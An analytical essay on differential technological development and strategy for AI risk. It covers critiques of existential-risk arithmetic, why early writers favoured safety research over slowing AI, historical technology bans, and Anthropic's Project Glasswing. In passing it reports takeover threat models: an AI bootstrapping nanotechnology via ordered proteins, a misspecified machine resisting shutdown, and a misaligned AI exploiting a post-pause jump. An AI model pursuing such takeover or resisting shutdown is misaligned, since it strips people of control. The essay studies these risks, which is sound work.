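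At a 20% risk per century, a civilisation that survives this century has an expected 500 years, counting the present century. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 5 years, not the 10 million in Bostrom's comparison.

Assuming that each century is more valuable than the last helps only somewhat. If value rose as the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth about 4.5 times the value of the present century. A permanent defence that cut the risk in every century by 90% would be worth more, at 45 centuries, but that is still far below Bostrom's figures.

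The stakes can be very large if the danger is temporary. Thorstad considers a dangerous period with a 20% risk per century, followed by a safe one with a risk of 0.01% per century. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. The same cut is worth about 3 centuries if the period lasts twenty, and about 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

Differential technological development depends on a similar hope, that the period of vulnerability will end when the defence arrives. But a defence against replicators ends only the danger from replicators, and later inventions may be worse. Thorstad is sceptical that people will become wise enough to control them. He also examines an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects richer societies to spend more on safety because extra consumption is worth less to them. Thorstad objects that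 in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. He also objects that Aschenbrenner assumes societies spend the right amount on safety, which is unlikely for a benefit that everyone shares. Thorstad leaves open whether artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period, as Bostrom hoped superintelligence would.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) also examined a calculation from 2013 in which Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10^16 lives in all. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average, which makes even a tiny reduction seem very valuable. But to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would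 need to bring its risk below about two in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20%.

His second complaint is that people often calculate the benefit of removing one risk as if there were no others. In one published model, a large biosecurity programme cost between 13 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. That may still be good value, but charities can save a year of life today for roughly $100, which is in the same range. He also thinks the usual estimates of future population are too high, because standard forecasts allow for a large decline.

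The reply *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts that these corrections matter but argues that they are far too small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach near-perfect safety, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first. The value of preventing a disaster today then falls by a factor of 100. If the future could contain 10^52 people, that still leaves 10^50.

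The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on multiplying small, invented probabilities by enormous, speculative populations. The same method would justify nearly any project with some chance of affecting the distant future. People who distrust the method can reasonably prefer Thorstad's lower estimates, though these depend just as heavily on a guess about the risk in future centuries.

The case for reordering holds even without the enormous numbers. If a civilisation that avoids extinction can expect only 500 more years, the illustrative probabilities above give full speed an average of 350 years of advanced civilisation. Reordering gives 384, even after losing 20 years to the delay, and would stay ahead for any delay of up to about 60 years. The lower stakes help the permanent ban, since people living under it would also have about 500 years, and ordinary life is worth something.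 If a year in the advanced civilisation were worth only 5% more than an ordinary one, the ban would narrowly beat reordering, but at 10% more, reordering would win.

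## Why writers on AI risk chose ordering over restraint

The people who wrote most about the dangers of superintelligence between 2008 and 2015 rarely asked for a halt to work on it. They wanted research on making AI safe to get ahead of research on making it powerful. Yet they largely shared Bostrom's priorities, and by his calculation a hundred-year halt would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

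### The premise about bans

Maxipok gives no reason to avoid restraint. These writers had to add a political premise, that an attempt to stop AI would fail, to get from maxipok to a preference for safety research.

Hypothetical figures show how much depends on that premise. Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of existential disaster, and a group can fund either safety research, which would lower the risk to 18%, or a campaign for a long halt, which would lower it to 10% if it succeeded. The campaign is the better choice if its chance of success is above 20%. But if a failed campaign would raise the risk to 21%, because the most careful developers would stop while others carried on, the campaign needs a chance of about 27%. With only a 5% chance, it would be worse than doing nothing.

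Two people who accept maxipok and agree on all these figures could still disagree about what to do if one puts the chance of a successful halt at 2% and the other at 40%. Most of the early texts cover that chance in only a few paragraphs.

### Yudkowsky's chapter

Yudkowsky had called Joy's remedies unworkable in 2000. He explained why at more length in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter he wrote in 2006 for a book that Bostrom co-edited. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

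- **Unanimous:** one defector, or a small group of them, can ruin the strategy.
- **Majoritarian:** most members of some large group must go along, such as a legislature or the countries of the United Nations.
- **Local:** enough talent, determination and money in one place will do.

He argued that speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, while slowing a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy. Halting a technology tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. He advised readers to work out how far they could speed up or slow down each technology, and then to ask which ones they wanted first.

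Eliezer Yudkowsky planned mainly for what he called a first-mover effect, in which an AI that could improve its own intelligence might gain so much power, so quickly, that its goals would determine everything that happened afterwards. In his illustration, the AI works out how to design proteins, orders some by courier, and has molecular nanotechnology within about a week. If that is possible, one careless laboratory is enough for a catastrophe, even if most AIs are friendly. He also thought it useless for developers to agree to build only weak AIs, unless the weak ones could stop anyone from building a strong one. Just as anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually turn up the ace of clubs, he argued, developers who keep building AIs will eventually build a strong one.

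The same effect made research look attractive. If the first superintelligence determines what happens afterward, people need to build a safe one only once, in one place, before anyone builds an unsafe one. Yudkowsky called such a machine "Friendly AI". He expected the technical problem to be extremely hard, but a small group could start work on it, and he thought raising a hundred million dollars would be vastly easier than achieving global political change.

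Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to be developed before molecular nanotechnology, because Friendly AI would help people control nanotechnology and he could not see how nanotechnology would make AI friendlier. He considered faster computers a net harm, since they make AI easier to build without making it safer. He joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Even so, he did not propose limits on computer chips.

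He did not oppose all regulation. If AI improved slowly enough that no single project would be decisive, governments might require researchers to report their plans for keeping AI friendly, or penalise them when their AIs did damage. He also said that the only defence against a hostile superintelligence is not to build it, and called this "excellent advice".

The chapter's argument is weakest on how long a restriction must last. A permanent ban may well need unanimity, but a twenty-year slowdown gives safety researchers twenty more years and, by his own classification, needs only a majority. He set the slowdown aside as difficult, although he expected the technical project he recommended to be extremely difficult too.

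### The texts of 2012 to 2015

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then colleagues of Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute, renamed the idea "differential intellectual progress" in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). The term means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. The change from "technological" to "intellectual" matters for AI because the missing protection may be mathematics or philosophy rather than a device.

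In Muehlhauser and Salamon's version of differential technological development, work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI is a safe one. People can meet this requirement by speeding up safety work alone, whereas Bostrom's definition includes both slowing some technologies and speeding up others. Muehlhauser and Salamon did say that humanity might choose to prevent AI, but they were forecasting what could delay its arrival, not recommending that choice.

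Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), written for people whose main aim is to reduce suffering, suggests as a rule of thumb that advancing technology may do more harm than good, with plenty of exceptions. Even so, its remedies involve speeding up other kinds of progress, such as greater philosophical sophistication, a more cosmopolitan outlook and better institutions for cooperation.

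In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still called for both slowing harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, and he defended slowing research against the objection that it is futile. He imagined a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a field because of what it might lead to, and scientists who protest that somebody else will do the work anyway. Bostrom pointed out that nobody makes this argument when a policymaker offers to increase funding, although it would apply just as well.

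Bostrom also considered some kinds of progress undesirable. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary for a reading group on his book, he thought that faster computer hardware was probably bad on balance from an impersonal point of view. He also had doubts about brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail for it to run. Emulations might inherit human values, but the research could first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without inheriting its values.

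Yet Bostrom did not call for a halt to AI. Near the end of the book, he explained why by comparing humanity to children playing with a bomb. A child ought to put it down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and he considered the chance that they would all put it down "almost negligible". Yudkowsky made the same argument about unanimity.

In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed proposals to relinquish artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. These proposals included outlawing AGI and restricting computer hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment as unviable because no comparable general-purpose technology had ever been given up for good. They took regulation more seriously, and discussed review boards, surveillance and differential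 technological progress as forms of it. They admitted that worldwide surveillance would meet strong political resistance, but added that frontier research tends to need large investments, which governments might detect with less intrusive methods.

"For good" is a demanding standard, because thirty years might be all that safety researchers needed.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, came to the subject from mainstream AI research. In 2014 he joined a discussion prompted by Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared the belief in superintelligence to a religion. Russell thought the danger was real, because a machine that pursues a badly specified goal will often push everything the goal leaves out to an extreme, and will resist being switched off so that it can finish its task. But he wrote that nobody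 in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that given AI's potential benefits such regulation seemed "both infeasible and misdirected". He wanted AI researchers to aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values rather than pure intelligence, much as nuclear fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job.

Russell calls regulation both infeasible and misdirected, which are separate objections. The first is a reason to give up on regulation even for people who would like it to work, while the second is a reason not to want it at all. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, a summary by the Cambridge research centre CSER, words the phrase as "misguided and misdirected", which leaves out the feasibility objection.

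### How slowing dropped out

None of these texts argues that slowing AI would be bad in principle, and Bostrom's says outright that people should slow dangerous technologies. But nearly all the work people organised and funded was aimed at advancing safety work instead. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on strategy, lists raising awareness, forming a Friendly AI team, finding ways to confine an AI, and differential technological development among the options. In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, Yudkowsky (2013) explained that his institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), saw its main task as doing research and encouraging others to do it, "rather than trying to stop 'bad' actors from creating AI". He thought nobody, good or bad, knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known and stable preferences, so keeping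 AI away from bad actors would not help unless good ones could make it safe.

In January 2015 many leading AI researchers signed an open letter in favour of making AI robust and beneficial. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote the first draft of the list of research priorities that accompanied it. The list covers economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods, and describes the work as a significant expansion of the field of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, then used a gift from Elon Musk to fund 37 research projects.

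Writers on AI risk had a sensible reason to focus on speeding up safety work rather than slowing capability work, whether or not bans are effective. Suppose that 20 people work on safety and 10,000 on capability. Hiring another 20 safety researchers doubles the smaller field, whereas persuading 20 people to leave the larger one shrinks it by 0.2%. When almost nobody was working on safety, a small effort could speed it up considerably. But this advantage shrinks as the safety field grows, and a single law can slow a whole industry, so the calculation is different for a government than for a small charity.

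A weak form of restraint did survive. In Katja Grace's experience, people worried about AI generally agreed that they should not actively speed it up themselves. Grace runs AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gave the first long account of why hardly anyone had gone further.

### Three explanations

The best-documented explanation is that these writers thought AI development could not be halted. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, and Sotala and Yampolskiy all said so in print, and Russell partly did. Yudkowsky was still making the argument in 2022, in passages that Grace quotes. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He also predicted that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

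This explains why nobody campaigned for a permanent ban. It doesn't explain as well why so few people studied temporary measures, because Yudkowsky's figures allow for a year or two of delay and he regarded the technical work as urgent.

Another explanation is that these writers wanted superintelligence. Their work offers plenty of evidence that they expected great things from it. Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI with nanotechnology could get rid of disease altogether, and that curing cancer was too small an ambition. Russell opposed regulating basic research, citing the potential benefits. Bostrom included superintelligence in his 2002 list of technologies worth speeding up.

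People who are careful about risk can still want the benefits of superintelligence, because it might protect them from other dangers that accumulate while they wait for it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished "state risks", such as asteroid impacts, which grow with the time spent in a vulnerable condition, from "step risks", which come from a single transition. The arrival of superintelligence is mainly a step risk, so waiting reduces it only if people use the time to prepare.

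Suppose that building superintelligence carries a 20% existential risk now and would carry a 15% risk after twenty years of preparation, and that a safe superintelligence would end all other existential risks. If those other risks total 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving both the wait and the development of superintelligence is about 83%, compared with 80% for building it now. If they total 0.5% a year, the chance with waiting falls to about 77%, so waiting is a mistake. The two policies are equal at about 0.3% a year. Nick Beckstead made a similar argument in 2015, in a passage that Grace also quotes. He found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce the world's total exposure to the most extreme risks.

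Grace also suspects a more personal motive. A delay of a few decades matters little to posterity, but it could mean that people alive today die just before a cure for ageing. She thinks that some people also enjoyed the intellectual project too much to give it up, and that others hated being on the same side as Luddites. These are her impressions from conversations, and the published texts do not confirm them. A wish to live long enough to benefit would also be hard to reconcile with *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom gave safety priority over speed.

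Safety advocates may also have wanted to keep the goodwill of AI researchers and their funders, though this explanation has the least support in the early texts. Later writers gave this reason openly. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who predicted that a push for regulation would fail and would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave goodwill as one of several reasons against slowing AI. In Grace's summary, he said that AI developers and safety advocates were friends, which made developers more likely to take safety seriously.

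Earlier writers plausibly felt the same. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a taboo in AI research against even discussing human-level machines, and an outsider who wanted to be heard had good reason to be polite. People seldom write that they are holding back to avoid giving offence, so the absence of such statements is weak evidence against this explanation.

Writers who avoided the subject of a slowdown for fear of being called Luddites could be called that anyway. In December 2015, a think tank used the label for leading AI researchers because they had warned about AI, although they had mostly asked for more research. Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that managing the risks of powerful technologies was common sense.

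These writers probably chose ordering over restraint mainly because they believed a halt was impossible. They gave this reason themselves, and it fits what they did. Their hopes for superintelligence and their ties to AI researchers may explain why they accepted that belief on so little evidence.

### Grace's essay

Grace complains most about a double standard. In her caricature, people spend a decade and a half trying to build a godlike machine of perfect goodness, then give up because it is too hard. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous machines, they call this unrealistic because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She argues that if technical problems had discouraged them as easily, they would never have started on AI safety.

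She blames part of this on a habit of treating every force as either zero or infinite. If a delay cannot last forever, people count it as no delay. If a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they count it as worthless. She thinks even a year could be valuable, since eight billion people would each have another year in which to do something useful, and politics and public opinion can change quickly. (She also lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, which bear on whether bans fail.)

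By "slowing down" she means less AI progress in general, a shift from riskier work to safer work, or a halt to some kinds of work until developers can show that they are safe. She recognises the shift to safer work as differential progress and says that people already took it seriously, but she found no one working to slow AI now and saying so plainly.

Much of the essay concerns the fear that if careful developers slow down, reckless ones will win. Grace tests this with a simple game between two players. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10 units. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players have. The table gives one player's average result.

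| Chance that building destroys everything | Both build | Builds alone | Holds back alone | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 9 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Certain | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

With no risk of destruction, a player does better by building no matter what the other does, which is the usual picture of an arms race. If destruction is certain, a player does better by never building. At a 50% risk, each player should copy the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back, and neither gains by breaking the agreement.

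With these payoffs, copying is the best policy when the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, the game is an ordinary arms race. This is a problem for Grace's argument, because she reports that the typical AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%. But she says the payoffs are made up, and the penalty for extinction seems far too low, since it is no larger than the penalty for losing to a rival. If it were 100 units instead of 10, holding back together would be stable once the risk was above about 8%.

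In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If your rival does no safety work, putting all your effort into safety lowers your chance of building AI first from 50% to zero. In this model, that is still the best choice, because the rival who wins will be halfway to full safety. Grace admits that the model is sensitive to its settings, but it shows that racing is not the obvious response to a reckless competitor.

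She objects to the word "defection" in the argument about goodwill. Most AI researchers do not want to destroy the world, and many agree that the risk is serious, so asking them for caution is a way of cooperating with them. Safety advocates might fear retaliation, but that would not make them traitors. Even if they could not risk offending anyone, other people could make the case. She argues similarly that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to propose that both countries slow down.

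Grace (2023) made the argument about races to a wider audience in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, and added that the AI itself might win this race.

### Replies

Grace conceded to people who favour speed that steady progress may be safer than progress that stops and then jumps. Grace also conceded that safety research may be more productive when researchers have advanced systems to study, in which case it would be better to save any delay for later. Some readers worried that if chips keep improving during a pause, developers could train much larger systems as soon as it ended, which might make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

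Another reader thought that Grace had grouped too many different things together, some of which would not really slow AI. The reader also thought that safety depended mostly on good ideas and people to carry them out, and only partly on how fast developers went, though companies could still show more restraint without losing much. After Grace answered his post in an interview, Alexander was not sure that she disagreed with him.

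Grace's argument that clumsy regulation is good enough to buy time works only if protective work continues while dangerous work slows down, as Bostrom's full definition requires. She is right that officials can obstruct a field without understanding it, but if they obstruct safety research equally, the extra years are worth much less.

### Who changed position

Grace reported that people moved towards her view as she argued with them during 2022, and some of the best-known changes of position came soon afterwards. Russell and Tegmark, who had drafted research priorities in 2015, both signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. That September, Fortune reported Russell's demand for "red lines" that would put a company at risk if it crossed them. He complained that governments had let the technology industry do what it wanted for too many decades. A pause in training the most powerful models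 comes close to what Russell had called infeasible in 2014, although his new position does not strictly contradict that remark, which was about basic research.

Yudkowsky moved furthest, calling in 2023 for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs and saying that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Bostrom had proposed something similar in 2002 for countries that developed nanotechnology without controls. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

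He had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, though he had not become optimistic about politics. In the hypothetical example above, losing hope in a technical solution is enough to reverse the choice. If safety research would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, a campaign for a halt that does no harm when it fails needs just a 1% chance of success to match it. If failure would raise the risk by one percentage point, the campaign needs a 10% chance.

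## Whether the order of technologies can be changed

Bostrom's proposal depends on the claims that people cannot keep a profitable technology from arriving and that they can change when it arrives. These claims are in some tension, because delaying a technology takes some of the same power as banning it. Speeding up a defence takes much less power, so evidence that people can do that is not evidence that they can delay a technology.

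### Four technologies that people held back

Bostrom thought a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals was good enough even if some people broke it. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members only to halve their consumption over about a decade, partly because good substitutes weren't ready. As chemical companies developed substitutes, governments tightened the schedule to make rich countries stop by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Somebody still broke the ban, and in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012. Later work traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell again, and the ozone layer is still recovering.

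Joy cited biological weapons as evidence that relinquishment can work. The United States gave them up in 1969, and the treaty banning them came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak from one of its plants killed at least 66 people in 1979, but Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. The treaty still has no inspectors. Even so, governments stopped developing these weapons openly, and few have tried to acquire them. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed to this, because American officials had already concluded that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones.

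American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered none for about 30 years, although no law banned nuclear power. Protests, lawsuits and changing safety rules made reactors more expensive, while high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand made them less attractive. Nielsen calls this kind of result a de facto ban, and says engineers have explored far fewer nuclear designs than they might have. Breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, are a likely example. The United States cancelled its main breeder project in 1983 and France closed its largest breeder in the 1990s. Cheap uranium was part of the reason, though, and Russia kept building breeders.

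The most recent case is the restriction on ASML's chipmaking machines. Since 2019 the Dutch government has not allowed the company to sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. A Chinese chipmaker still made fairly advanced chips on older machines, about five years after the leading Taiwanese chipmaker. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generated the light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If it takes until 2030, the restriction will have held for about 11 years.

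| Technology | What people slowed | For how long | By what means | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Production almost everywhere | Since the 1990s | Treaty, substitutes, aid to poorer countries | Illegal production after 2012 |
| Biological weapons | Open state programmes | About 50 years | Treaty without inspectors, taboo, low demand | Soviet programme |
| Nuclear power | New reactors in the United States | About 30 years | Protest, lawsuits, safety rules, weak demand | Other countries kept building |
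| Chipmaking machines | Chinese access to the best machines | Since 2019 | Export licences and a single supplier | Older machines and a home-built prototype |

All four restrictions had gaps, as Bostrom would have predicted, but each still delayed the technology it covered by years or decades. They support Nielsen's point that an imperfect ban, like a house lock, is still worth having.

The Soviet programme is the main evidence for Bostrom's view. A superpower broke the ban on a huge scale for nearly two decades without anyone proving it, and a similar breach of a ban on replicators could have been fatal.

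Delaying a machine also does not necessarily delay its uses by the same amount. The Chinese company Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download and run. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, its hacking ability matches that of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Chinese developers have been able to fall back on older machines, imported chips and more efficient methods. The gap might be smaller without the export controls, but delaying the equipment by about a decade has not delayed Chinese AI by a similar amount.

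### When bans hold

In a chapter based partly on his paper with Sandbrink and Hobbs, Anders Sandberg reviews a longer list of attempts to control technology. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but people could easily copy the code across borders. Decades of drug prohibition have not prevented widespread production. But a 1995 treaty banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and most countries banned human cloning, which few people wanted anyway.

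Sandberg concludes that bans can work if a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, if few people want it, or if one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, if the rewards are large, or if many parties are involved. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. He expects that somebody will eventually develop any deadly technology that is cheap and easy to hide, regardless of the law.

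His list is not a random sample. Technologies that people abandoned early leave little trace, so it may miss some successes. Some of the cases it includes may not be successes. For example, countries agreed in 1977 not to use the weather as a weapon, but nobody has yet found a militarily useful way to do so.

Sandberg also found that bans affect research and business more than the technology itself, because criminals already break the law, while scientists need funding and permission. Drug prohibition therefore did more to stop studies of the drugs than their use. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reorder technologies, because people developing a defence usually work in the open and are the easiest to stop. In her essay on slowing AI, Grace gives the example of vaccines against group A streptococcus, which American regulators barred from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although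 the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the objection that reordering several technologies at once would take even more cooperation, but argues that delaying advanced AI by a year might reduce the total risk even if nobody could slow nanotechnology or synthetic biology. A delay of centuries would not be useful, because one of the other technologies would probably arrive first.

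### How prices steer invention

Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the way prices, taxes and subsidies influence what people invent. The best-known application to the environment is *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012) by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues. In their model, scientists choose to improve either a clean technology or a dirty one, depending on which they expect to be more profitable. If customers can easily switch between the two, the more advanced technology has the larger market, so it attracts more scientists and gets further ahead.

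Leaving out a small term for improvements made in the current period, and assuming that research is equally hard on both sides, the model gives

clean profit ÷ dirty profit = (1 + q) × (A_c ÷ A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here q is the subsidy for clean research, and A_c and A_d measure how productive the clean and dirty technologies are. The share of income that goes to machines is α, and ε measures how easily customers can switch. If α is one-third and ε is 3, the exponent is 4/3. When the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one, clean research earns 40% as much as dirty research, and a subsidy of about 150% makes up the difference. When the clean technology is 80% as productive, a subsidy of 35% is enough. Once the clean technology is more productive, scientists choose it without a subsidy.

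The policy can therefore be temporary, but a government that delays it and lets the dirty technology get further ahead will need a larger subsidy.

Aghion and a different group of colleagues tested the idea on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005, counting patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. Fuel taxes differ between countries and carmakers sell in different places, so the researchers estimated the fuel price relevant to each company by weighting national prices according to where it had sought patents in earlier years.

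When fuel prices were 10% higher, companies filed about 10% more clean patents and 6–7% fewer dirty ones. Companies with a history of dirty patents tended to keep filing them. In a simulation, fuel prices had to rise by about 40% from their 2005 level for the stock of clean inventions to overtake the stock of dirty ones within about 15 years.

This is good evidence that people can change the relative speed of two technologies, and a single tax did both things Bostrom asked for. It is less useful as a guide to dangerous technologies, because patents are only a rough measure of progress and electric cars compete with petrol cars for the same buyers. A vaccine does not compete with an engineered virus, so making the virus more expensive to develop will not create customers for the vaccine.

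People mostly buy protection after they have seen the danger. Nielsen describes a "safety loop" that works well when customers themselves bear an obvious risk. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, rival manufacturers quickly learned to make safer aircraft. The loop works badly when the harm is slow or hard to measure, or when it falls on other people. Earlier research and large government orders helped companies produce a Covid-19 vaccine within a year, when the previous record was about four years, but here too most of the money came after the virus had appeared.

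Governments can also buy a technology early to make it cheaper. Sandberg reports that the price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings would cut the price by 89%. The first doublings cost little because few panels have been shipped, so a small amount of early support can lower the price considerably. Some of the fall may have had other causes, in which case buying panels sped it up less than these figures imply. For decades, solar power was too expensive to compete. It became competitive because governments and others kept paying for it.

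### The conditions that Sandbrink and co-authors set

Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and two others also use solar power as the model for their paper. They say their approach requires anticipating what a technology will do and changing its timing relative to other technologies, and they find that both are "sometimes viable". They present the approach as an addition to other kinds of governance. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that it can still help, as clean energy has, after a harmful technology has spread widely.

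The most convincing example in Sandberg's chapter is encryption. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break most of the codes now in use. This gave researchers time to design codes meant to resist such a computer, and the US standards agency published the first finished standards in 2024, before anybody had built one. But the standards protect no one until people adopt them. Spies can also store encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists, so the new codes have to be in use years before then.

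A safety technology that arrives late can meet resistance, as happened with nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons with electronic locks that required a code. The armed forces resented them, installation lagged for years, and Sandberg cites a claim that some of the codes were all zeros. He takes this as evidence that people should build safety in from the start.

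Sandberg's conditions for success come down to a few practical questions:

- Does the protective technology act directly on the problem, and can people agree on whether it works?
- Is there already a basic version to improve, or a neglected field where a little money would go far?
- Can research funding speed it up, or does it depend on something money cannot buy?
- Will it be cheap and simple enough to spread to wherever people need it?
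- Can people make the protective technology itself safe?

Screening orders for synthetic DNA does fairly well on this list. It acts directly on the problem, because a company can refuse to make a dangerous sequence, and a basic version already exists. It does worse on diffusion, because a criminal needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, or a benchtop machine that prints DNA.

He also gives a reason to expect acceleration to be easier than restraint. Suppose 20 laboratories independently consider a dangerous experiment, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If 20 funders independently consider a valuable defence, and each has a 5% chance of supporting it, the chance that at least one does is also about 64%, but here that outcome is desirable. The argument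 works best for projects that one funder can afford, and doesn't help with a defence that only works if nearly everyone adopts it.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their own software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access". The term fits because defenders and attackers want the same technology, and the company could only choose who got it first.

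The company added about 150 organisations on 2 June. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the model days later, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. The order also covered Mythos 5, the version reserved for Glasswing partners, so defenders also lost access to that model.

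The first partners had nine weeks before the public got a comparable model from the same company. Their lead over attackers was probably longer, because the public version had safeguards. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploiting known flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview's lead over its nearest competitor was perhaps four months. An attacker who wants no safeguards can use a downloadable model, and the best of these are six or seven months behind. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

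Half a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for the original 50, and about two months less for those that joined in June. It is less clear what they gained from this particular model. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, which is mainly an attacker's skill, but could not tell how much better it was at finding them. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and the programme offered up to $100 million in credits, so extra spending may explain many of the discoveries. The new model did raise fewer false alarms, but keeping it from attackers may have mattered more than giving it to defenders.

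Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier model's help. But outsiders cannot see most partners' repairs, and the only running count covers the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. The May figures for reports and patches come from a dashboard notice that Openwall (2026) reproduced, and the November figures come from a comparison by Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*.

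| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in five months, but the number without one tripled. Some of the reports were duplicates or mistakes, and finding real flaws didn't make the software less secure. But attackers with similar models can find the same flaws, so Anthropic is giving maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious one, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

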